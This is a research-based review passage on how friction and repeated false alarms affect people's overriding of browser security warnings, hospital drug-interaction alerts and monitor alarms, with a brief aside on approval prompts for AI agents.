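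Firefox also remembered an override by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who heeds the warning on one site but overrides it on another, which she visits nine times. Her click-through rate is 50% in Firefox (one override in two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine in ten), although she behaves the same way in both. Differences in how browsers remember overrides can distort other comparisons too, since Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, found four different policies among eight major browsers.

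Warnings about malware (software that harms the user's computer) showed the opposite pattern. Overriding them took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet people overrode 23.2% of Chrome's warnings and only 7.2% of Firefox's. Phishing warnings, about sites that trick people into giving away passwords, required the same numbers of clicks, and people again overrode Chrome's more often, by 18.0% to 9.1%. Akhawe and Felt concluded that the number of clicks probably did not cause the gap in SSL warnings either. They suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that an extra click rarely changes their minds once they have decided to go on. Nearly half of the people who overrode Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

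The malware comparison is also flawed because Chrome users saw more warnings about sites they trusted. If a respectable news site carried an advertisement from a blacklisted source, Chrome blocked the whole page and showed a warning, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues later found, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, that Chrome users clicked through 25.4% of malware warnings on sites they had visited before, but 13.1% on sites that were new to them. The daily rate ranged from 7% to 37% within a year, with no matching change in the number of clicks required. Other influences were therefore much larger than any effect of the second click, though it could still have had a small one.

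### Copying Firefox's warning into Chrome

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) removed most of these differences by showing both designs in the same browser. In August 2013 they randomly assigned Chrome users to see Chrome's usual warning, one of three versions of it with an added picture, or one of three copies of Firefox's warning. They recorded 130,754 warnings. People clicked through 67.9% of the usual warnings and 56.1% of those that copied Firefox's most closely. The design therefore accounted for about 12 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers' rates.

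To override the copies of Firefox's warning, people had to click a button marked "I Understand the Risks", which revealed a second button that opened the site. Of the people who clicked the first button, 98% also clicked the second, so Felt and colleagues ruled out the extra step as the reason the design worked. They also ruled out Firefox's picture of a watching figure and its plain grey styling, because removing the picture or restyling the page in Google's colours changed the override rate by less than half a percentage point. They suspected that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button was responsible.

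The 98% figure covers only people who clicked the first button. If 98% of them finished and 56.1% of everyone got through, about 57% must have clicked that button. Only about one point of the 12-point difference therefore arose between the two buttons, and the other 11 arose before the first click. Some of the people who never clicked may have believed the warning. Others may have wanted the site but not realised that "I Understand the Risks" led to it, or may have expected a long procedure.

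All three copies of Firefox's warning in the experiment required two clicks to open the site. Few people who clicked the first button stopped before the second, but without a one-click copy for comparison, the experimenters could not measure how many people the two-step layout discouraged from clicking the first.

Firefox's real warning had a third step, a separate window with technical details and a box for remembering the user's decision. The experimenters left this step out because Chrome could not store decisions at the time. In the 2013 data, about 15% of the Firefox users who reached this window did not continue to the site. If the same share of Chrome users had stopped there, the click-through rate would have fallen by another eight percentage points, and the complete Firefox design would explain about half the gap between the two browsers' rates. Felt and colleagues infer that the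 effect of a step may depend on how complex it is.

That is plausible, but unlike a plain click, the window took time to read, contained new information and looked like something for experts. People unticked the box for remembering the decision 21% of the time, so some did pay attention to it. But the technical details seem to have made little difference. Whether the certificate had expired, named the wrong site or lacked a trusted signature, 80% to 88% of people confirmed. Chrome explained the problem on the main page, and its click-through rate varied more, from 57% for expired certificates to 82% for certificates without a trusted signature. A forged certificate would normally lack a trusted signature, so Chrome users were most likely to override the type of warning that an attack would usually cause. Many harmless sites had the same fault, however, so this does not prove they were choosing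 badly.

### Making the safe choice stand out

By 2014 Google wanted a warning that people would understand and obey. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote the text in simple language. They also made the button for leaving bright blue and turned the option to continue into a dark grey text link, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, because even someone who doesn't read the text can see which choice the browser recommends.

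They then randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to four warnings, each of which appeared between 4,000 and 5,000 times.

| Text | Design | Adherence | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The new text raised adherence by only 1.2 points in the old design. Switching to the new grey design with the same text added another 26.2 points, so almost all of the improvement came from the design. But the blue button, the faint link and the extra click on "Advanced" all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

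The other results suggest that the extra click accounted for little of the effect. In the earlier experiment, a second click stopped only 2% of people who had started to override the warning. Here, changing the background from grey to yellow lowered adherence by five points, although the number of clicks stayed the same. Hiding the link may have had a larger effect than the click it added, because users had to discover that they could override the warning. Felt and colleagues also think people assume that the browser advises against a hidden option.

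When Google released the new design to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the change. But people understood the warning little better than before. Felt and colleagues showed survey respondents the warning texts in a neutral layout and asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Respondents could choose between a hacker reading the email, which was correct, and the computer catching malware. With Chrome's new text, 49% answered correctly, compared with 38% for the old text, but random guessing would have given 50%. Felt and colleagues also asked what a hacker might see if the respondent ignored a warning on a bank's website. Of those who read the new text, 65% chose an answer that included documents on their own computer and photos their friends had posted, while only 18%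 chose just their bank statements.

People may also turn back because they do not know what continuing would do. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities respond to security and privacy messages. Participants hesitated, avoided the choice, explored to find out more or sought help because they were unsure what would happen next. If someone avoids the link to continue because they are unsure what it does, the browser records adherence even though the person has not judged the risk.

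### Did people make better decisions?

Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings in their 2014 experiment were caused by real attacks, so they could not check whether the extra people who turned back had been in danger. Adherence rose from 37% to 62%, so overrides fell from 6,300 to 3,800 per 10,000 warnings. Suppose that one SSL warning in 10,000 was caused by an attack (an invented figure) and that the design deterred people equally in attacks and false alarms. Then, for every 10,000 warnings, it prevented an average of 0.25 attacks and kept people away from about 2,500 harmless pages. That is an improvement only if an attack is at least 10,000 times as bad as a lost visit, which might well be true for a dissident logging in to Facebook but not for someone looking up a bus timetable.

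The design made people less willing to override the warning, which helps only if they were too willing before. Felt and her co-authors preferred to err on the side of caution, and they hoped that low click-through rates would push site owners to fix their certificates. The malware warnings are easier to judge. Nearly all were correct, so Akhawe and Felt put their ideal click-through rate close to zero.

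Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) by testing extra steps on links they knew to be safe or dangerous. In their main experiment, 1,573 people in the United States played employees working through an email inbox with real and phishing links. One group went straight to the site when they clicked a link. A second group saw the address and had to confirm it. A third had to drag the pieces of the address into place, which took effort but was impossible to get wrong. The rest had to pick out, highlight or retype the part of the address that identifies the site. If their answer did not match the link, a page showed them the mismatch and let them continue, report the email or go back.

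| Step after clicking a link | Typical time | Phishing links visited | Real links visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| Confirm the address | 3 seconds | 57.2% | 87.9% |
| Drag the address into place | 6–7 seconds | 61.0% | 89.4% |
| Identify the site | 6–10 seconds | 35.0% | 82.1% |

Dragging the address took about twice as long as confirming it but did not prevent more phishing. Highlighting the site's name took about as long as dragging, but people who did it visited far fewer phishing links. The useful steps made people look at the evidence they needed. Retyping worked especially well against misspelled names such as "mircosoft", because people tended to type the name they expected and then saw that it did not match. When retyping, they visited 17% of these links, compared with 79% with no extra step.

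These tasks also seem to have made people better at telling phishing links from real ones. If leaving a link unvisited counts as treating it as phishing, sensitivity (d′) works out to about 0.7 with no extra step, 1.0 with confirming or dragging, and 1.3 with identifying the site. After a wrong answer in the highlighting or retyping task, a page showed people the mismatch, and they went on to about nine in ten real sites but only about half of the phishing ones.

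Still, the results do not justify putting such a task on every link. If one link in 1,000 were phishing, the tasks would prevent about 0.4 phishing visits and 85 visits to real sites per 1,000 links. The fall in real visits was not statistically significant, and participants were playing a role and may have been unusually suspicious after seeing several phishing emails. But even a much smaller loss would matter when nearly every link is safe. Lain and colleagues recommend using the tasks occasionally and where security matters most, such as in companies.

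In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Users' reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning depended on the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, explained most bad decisions. An extra step can help someone who has not noticed a false address but only annoy someone who knows that her office printer has an unsigned certificate.

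### Other browsers and fewer false alarms

If a browser removes the option to override a warning, a determined user may find another way to the site. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that Chrome let people bypass malware warnings because they might otherwise turn off the protection altogether, or open the site in a browser that did not block it. The original browser would then record that the user had turned back. Felt and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory study in which some participants asked to change browsers because Firefox's SSL warning was too complicated to get through. After releasing their own design, they watched Google's help pages and saw no complaints from people who could not find the link to continue, but they had no direct measure of how many people switched browsers.

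When Mozilla redesigned the warnings in its Firefox browser, it asked people how they would respond to them. According to CASC (2019), an industry group for certificate authorities, 22–55% fewer people said they would ignore the new warnings, and 29–60% fewer said they would open the page in another browser. These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently when a warning actually blocks a page they want.

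Browser makers have also tried to remove the need for a decision. Acer and colleagues expected that four changes to Chrome would replace about a quarter of its certificate warnings, for instance by telling people with a wrong clock to correct it. Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) describes a feature that tries the encrypted version of a site first and adds no new error pages. Early data suggested that it had increased encrypted requests by at least 1.5%.

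Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask permission before first opening a public site that offers no encryption. The warning has one button for continuing and another for returning. To limit interruptions, Chrome does not repeat it for sites the user visits regularly. In a trial, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week.

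Changes like these make override rates from different years hard to compare. Suppose people override 60 of every 100 warnings, and engineers then remove 25 false alarms, 20 of which people would have overridden. People now override 40 of the remaining 75 warnings, so the rate falls from 60% to 53% even though overriding is no harder and nobody has become more cautious.

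## What happened when hospitals made drug alerts harder or easier to override?

Some drugs that are safe alone are dangerous together. For example, warfarin makes blood clot less easily, and a common antibiotic slows its removal from the body, so a patient who takes both may bleed. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the patient's other drugs against a database of known interactions and shows an alert if it finds a match. Experts agree on which pairs are the most and least dangerous, but they disagree about many of the pairs in between. Doctors can safely prescribe some of these if they monitor the patient.

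Hospitals have used alerts that take very different amounts of effort to override.

| Kind of alert | What a doctor has to do to go ahead |
|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing, because the notice does not interrupt the order |
| Soft stop | Click to dismiss the alert |
| Soft stop with a reason | Choose a reason from a list or type one |
| Near-hard stop | Get past a deliberately awkward obstacle, such as phoning a pharmacist |
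| Complete hard stop | Going ahead is impossible, so the doctor has to cancel one of the drugs |

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Doctors could ignore a reminder. After a warning they had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and after a mandatory alert they had to revise it. The share of flagged prescriptions that never went out was 1.0% for reminders, 54.2% for warnings and 96.9% for mandatory alerts.

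The difficulty of overriding the alerts probably explains much of this difference, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random, and doctors may have agreed more often with the mandatory alerts. Doctors' responses also varied with the kind of problem. They dropped 68% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists rewrote the dosing rule for a children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, but in May it flagged 3,022, and doctors dropped most of them. The share of all flagged prescriptions that doctors dropped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, although Tang and colleagues report no change in how hard the alerts were to override.

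### Two trials in Philadelphia

A randomised trial can separate the effect of how hard an alert is to override from the effect of the kind of problem it flags. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial that they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006. To try to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that slows warfarin's removal from the body, they randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, into two groups.

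In one group, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians in the other group saw no new alert, but a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the risk, as was the hospital's practice before the trial. Clinicians in either group might therefore speak to a pharmacist, but without the new alert, the order went ahead unless the pharmacist changed the clinician's mind.

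Strom and Schinnar counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the other group when the alert would have appeared. By this measure, the alert cut the override rate from 86.5% to 42.8%. Its effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

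The ten-minute limit makes these figures hard to interpret. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after an order and persuaded the doctor to cancel it, the call would not have counted. A doctor who saw the alert and reordered the drug more than ten minutes later would have counted as complying. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 reorders after an alert were for warfarin. The alert told clinicians who wanted warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, so some of those 78 reorders may have come from clinicians who had followed the instruction.

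The hospitals' ethics board at first questioned the ethics of withholding the alert from half the clinicians, because it seemed so obviously useful. After about six months, the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it to prevent infection. The other two waited for warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. The four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

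The four delays amount to about 2% of the 194 alerts, but the alerts concerned only 52 patients, so roughly one patient in 13 had a delay. In these cases an override would have been appropriate, but it came too late or not at all. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, because they did not review how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons such as HIV.

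The same group also tested a much smaller obstacle, a custom alert that clinicians had to respond to before continuing. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared it with a commercial passive alert among 1,963 clinicians, half of whom saw each version. The alerts concerned warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can also cause bleeding. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones.

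Requiring a response therefore produced no detectable improvement, though the estimate was imprecise and is compatible with anything from a modest benefit to twice the odds of an unwanted order. The difference between the two trials suggests that one more click matters much less than having to phone someone, which fits the small effect of a second click in Chrome. But the drug pairs also differed, and doctors may have considered the painkillers less dangerous.

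### When doctors phone anyway

Doctors will phone a pharmacist to override an alert if they want the drug enough. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wanted to override a contraindication alert had to ask a pharmacist for a password that changed daily, then enter it with a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts, or 65.3%. The alerts were rare, so calling each time was tolerable, and the pharmacist could explain the risk during the call.

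Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded harm from drug interactions in the patients whose doctors had overridden an alert. But with only 111 overrides, the true rate of harm could have been as high as about 3%. The doctors may have had good reasons to persist, or the phone call may not have been enough to stop some bad prescriptions.

The log originally contained 1,449 alerts for these 170 cases. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert, found that they had cancelled the order, and entered it again. Others cancelled on purpose, thought about it, and then asked for the password. Either way, the log showed an apparent acceptance followed by an override, even though the doctor ended up prescribing both drugs. Nasuhara and colleagues therefore merged repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and drug pair. Otherwise, doctors' trouble with the procedure would have made the alerts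 look more persuasive.

### Why 100% acceptance is not agreement

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One displayed alerts differently depending on their severity and used hard stops for the most dangerous drug pairs. The other displayed all alerts without distinguishing their severity. The hospitals produced 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

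| Severity | Acceptance with severity levels | Acceptance without severity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate under the hard stop follows from the software's design. A doctor has to give up one of the drugs even if she disagrees with the alert, and the log records an acceptance. The rate would still be 100% if every alert were wrong. If doctors at the two hospitals held similar views, about 34 of every 100 acceptances under the hard stop were voluntary and the block forced the other 66. The 34% acceptance rate under the soft stop only roughly measures agreement, because overriding an alert and heeding it take different amounts of effort.

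The moderate alerts are more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Perhaps doctors at the first hospital took these alerts more seriously because the alerts looked different from trivial ones. But the hospitals may also have had different patients, doctors and habits, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the alerts.

### A Boston hospital changes its software

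The most detailed evidence comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which made its alerts easier to override when it replaced its own record system with a commercial one from Epic on 31 May 2015. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared outpatient alerts in the last six months of the old system with those in the first six months of the new one. It counted an alert as accepted if the clinician cancelled the new drug or stopped the existing one.

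Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for moderate alerts, which clinicians could override in both systems. Several things had changed on the same day.

| Change | Old system | New system | Effect on the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stops | Blocked the most severe combinations | None | Overriding became possible |
| Reasons | Compulsory for overriding moderate alerts | Optional | Overriding took less effort |
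| Batching | A separate response to each alert | One click could dismiss several alerts | Overriding took less effort |
| Timing | Alert appeared when the clinician chose a drug | Alert appeared when the clinician signed the order | Heeding the alert meant redoing more work |
| Alert volume | About 2 interrupting interaction alerts per 100 orders | About 11 per 100 orders | More interruptions |
| Drug database | Short list that the hospital had refined over two decades | Large commercial list with few changes | More alerts of doubtful value |

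The new software could have required clinicians to give a reason for each override, but the hospital left that setting off. The software could not show hard stops or passive notices for drug interactions, so alerts at all three severity levels interrupted clinicians in much the same way, differing only in colour, icon and label.

Removing hard stops allowed acceptance of the most severe alerts to fall below 100%, but it doesn't explain how far acceptance fell. Five of the drug pairs that the old system had blocked most often also triggered alerts in the new system, and clinicians accepted only 28 of those 173 alerts (16%), even though an expert panel had said doctors should never prescribe these combinations. Much of the earlier 100% acceptance was therefore unwilling. Some clinicians may also have signed a batch of orders without reading the alert.

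To find out whether the larger database explained the fall, Wright and colleagues compared the same drug pairs before and after the change. The table gives four of the moderate pairs.

| Drug pair | Accepted in old system | Accepted in new system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |
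| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Levofloxacin and warfarin | 71 of 265 (26.8%) | 16 of 161 (9.9%) |

Acceptance fell even for identical pairs, so the addition of less important pairs cannot fully explain the drop. However, the situations in which the same pair triggered an alert may have changed. Alerts for amlodipine and simvastatin almost quadrupled, while the number accepted rose slightly, from 125 to 139. Wright and colleagues could not explain why the number of alerts for a single pair changed. The acceptance rate would fall if the new system repeated alerts for patients who already took both drugs, even if clinicians were just as willing to heed a first warning.

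For the two antibiotics paired with warfarin, the share of alerts that clinicians accepted roughly halved, from 30% (204 of 684) in the old system to 15% (77 of 502) in the new one. Extra alerts can't explain this fall, because the new system produced fewer alerts for these pairs. The fall was smaller than the 70% drop for citalopram and omeprazole.

The hospital then tested whether clinicians were ignoring alerts because there were too many. On 1 March 2016 it hid the least severe alerts unless a clinician asked to see them, which halved the number of interaction alerts that interrupted people. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for moderate ones. Wright and colleagues infer that alert fatigue had some effect but that other changes mattered more.

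The halving was a weaker test than it sounds because clinicians also saw alerts about allergies, doses, pregnancy and duplicate drugs. The total number of alerts fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Clinicians who had lost trust in the alerts might also have needed more than six months to regain it. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate cut in alerts brought a small improvement, but not how clinicians would have behaved if the hospital had never multiplied the alerts.

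Wright and colleagues think that changes in workflow, particularly the loss of clear differences between severity levels, probably did the most damage. They cite figures from Paterno and colleagues as support, describing them as the result of adding severity levels to one system. But Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals over the same year, which is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison would be. Nobody has isolated the effects of optional reasons, later alerts and one-click dismissal in Boston, and Wright and colleagues say that doing so would take a randomised trial.

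The study also did not measure whether the overrides were appropriate or whether more patients came to harm. It counted an override even when a doctor kept both drugs but ordered the blood tests that the alert recommended, which made some careful doctors look careless. Making the alerts easier to override could have let through more prescriptions that were dangerous, more that were sensible, or both.

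### Were the overrides right?

Researchers have tried to judge whether overrides were appropriate by reading patients' records. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), a panel assessed 496 overrides of moderate alerts in the same Boston hospital group, several years before Brigham and Women's changed its software. The panel judged 68.2% appropriate. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart problems.

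Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so their figure does not describe clinicians in general. It does show that even clinicians who override very often can be right most of the time. At the time, clinicians had to give a reason for each override, and the hospital group had already removed many false alarms from its database, so careless one-click dismissal or a badly chosen list of alerts alone can't explain the remaining inappropriate overrides.

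*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, reports that between 0% and 95% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate, depending on the study. The figures vary partly because hospitals warn about different things. At one hospital, software warned about two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) if doctors had prescribed both within 14 days, even if the patient had stopped one before starting the other. Doctors are nearly always right to override that alert, but they may be wrong to override one about two drugs that together can stop the heart.

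Researchers also judge appropriateness differently. Slight and colleagues' panel classed an override as inappropriate if the drug pair carried one of a list of serious risks, while the hospital with the 14-day rule relied on its pharmacists. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors initially accepted 11.8% of very severe alerts, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The study concludes that most of the overrides were justified. However, the pharmacists reviewed the same alerts and, for two frequent types, dismissed over 90% of them, so they may have shared the doctors' habits.

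In Shanghai, when pharmacists were online, the software sent them prescriptions for which a doctor had given a reason for rejecting a warning. The pharmacists approved about 80% of the prescriptions they reviewed in time. But they had only 30 seconds before the software released each prescription automatically, which left little time to check the patient's history.

How often an alert justifies action matters for deciding where to put a hard stop. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the risk or the alert was irrelevant. If new prescriptions had a similar mix, a hard stop on every alert would obstruct ten reasonable prescriptions for each one that needed changing. A hard stop makes more sense for a short list of drug pairs that hardly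 any patient should take.

### The reasons clinicians give

A hospital could try to sort good overrides from bad ones by asking clinicians for a reason. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the 177 different reasons that clinicians could choose from at ten US sites. Each site offered between three and 100 reasons, and some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

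Slight and colleagues checked 121 overrides that they considered appropriate and for which the clinician's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Clinicians ordered the test in time in only 43 of these cases (35.5%). Those who said they would adjust the dose did so more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Some clinicians may have intended to order the test but forgotten, since the alert closed once they chose a reason and the test required a separate order.

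These promises also make it less clear what an override means. In Slight and colleagues' sample, clinicians said they would monitor or adjust the dose as recommended in about 61% of overrides. They rejected the suggestion to avoid the combination but agreed to follow the accompanying advice. If they did, the alert had worked, even though the log recorded an override.

Clinicians who give an uninformative answer may still have a reason for overriding. Clinicians in the sample chose "other" for 98 overrides and left the explanation blank in 80 of them. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. In Hokkaido nearly all the recorded reasons were "others", which Nasuhara and colleagues suspect was due to negligence. But those doctors had already phoned a pharmacist for the password, and may have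 seen little point in giving their reasons again on the computer.

Recent records contain the same stock answers. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", at 33%. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study of 101,492 allergy alerts, clinicians overrode 98.9%. Their most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which does not mention an allergy and gives a later reader very little information about the patient.

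Recorded acceptances can be equally unreliable. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs for people with kidney disease. The order was already ticked, so accepting it took little effort, but doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed this way. Counting the first click as acceptance would have greatly overestimated how many patients got the drug.

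### Evidence from reviews and newer trials

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed studies of many kinds of hard stop, including alerts about unnecessary tests and missing paperwork. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, the review covered 32 articles, and four studies directly compared hard stops with soft stops. Hard stops worked better in three of the four and equally well in the other, which concerned renewing orders to restrain patients.

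None of the studies compared how many patients came to harm under hard and soft stops, so there is stronger evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do than that they make patients safer. The review also describes clinicians working around hard stops. When one hospital required doctors to record the aim of chemotherapy in a note template, they avoided the template and documented the aim no more often. In another study, users appeared to enter false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert. Such workarounds make both the patient's record and the measured override rate less reliable.

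More recent reviews have not settled whether drug alerts help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) covers 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Ten studies allowed drug-interaction alerts to be assessed separately, and only five of those found an improvement. Few studies measured patient outcomes, and most fell short of the review's quality standards. All four studies of passive alerts, which do not interrupt the prescriber, reported better prescribing, but none was randomised, so they do not show that a hospital can do without interruptions.

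Barnes, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing*, tested messages that recipients could ignore without clicking anything. Software at the University of Michigan looked for anticoagulant prescriptions that had become unsuitable, for instance because a patient's weight had changed. It randomly messaged either the prescriber or a specialist pharmacist. Within a week, 26% of the messages to prescribers and 21% of those to pharmacists led to a changed prescription, a difference that could be due to chance.

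Here, acting on a message took more work than ignoring it. Pharmacists spent an average of eight minutes on each one and needed a prescriber's help to change the drug. Effort was only one reason for leaving prescriptions alone. Both groups also often made no change when a patient was close to the limit for a different dose, such as someone whose weight moved back and forth across it. Almost all the changes they made were appropriate, so the messages were of some use despite the low response rate.

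Hospitals can also show fewer alerts instead of making each one harder to dismiss. In a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, the software warned only about interactions that the investigators considered high-risk. Staff gave patients 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This outcome is more useful than an acceptance rate because it counts the drugs that patients received, including those that doctors cancelled and then ordered again.

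## How do repeated alarms and approval prompts wear down the response?

Suppose an office smoke detector goes off whenever someone burns toast. The first few times, people get up and look for a fire. After the tenth time they stay at their desks, although getting up takes no more effort than before. This is called alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue when the alarms are on-screen messages. Friction makes it harder to act on a judgement, but fatigue reduces the attention people give each case, so they may never form a judgement.

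Fatigue and friction both push people towards the easiest response, which is dismissing an alarm or approving an AI agent's request. Fatigue therefore raises the override rate for alarms and lowers it for approval prompts.

A log seldom shows whether someone failed to respond because of fatigue or friction. A nurse who doesn't go to a beeping monitor may not have noticed it, or may have decided it wasn't worth the walk.

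### Why most alarms are false

Alarms about rare dangers are mostly false even when the detector is good. Suppose a heart monitor checks a patient 10,000 times, and the patient is in danger at 10 of those checks. The monitor sounds at 99% of the dangerous checks and at only 2% of the harmless ones. It produces about 10 true alarms and 200 false ones, so only about 5% of its alarms are true. This percentage is the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV). As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain, it follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

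PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the base rate, the share of checks at which the patient is in danger. H is the share of dangerous checks that set off the alarm, and F is the share of harmless checks that do. If the patient were in danger at one check in ten, 85% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. At the original base rate, F would have to fall from 2% to 0.1% for half the alarms to be true. A manufacturer could lower F by making the monitor wait for stronger signs of danger, but then the monitor would miss more emergencies. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

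The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and an AI agent asks about every command, the programmer sees 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

### How people adjust to false alarms

People tend to answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, a habit called probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

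Matching works badly if people cannot tell which alarms are true. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random. She will answer about six of the true alarms and miss about 19, and she will respond correctly to about 63 of the 100 alarms overall. If she answered every alarm, she would miss no true ones, and if she ignored every alarm, she would respond correctly to 75. Matching makes more sense if she has some clue about which alarms to answer, such as a glance at the patient.

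False alarms and missed dangers affect trust differently. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for failures on a gauge that was hard to read. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

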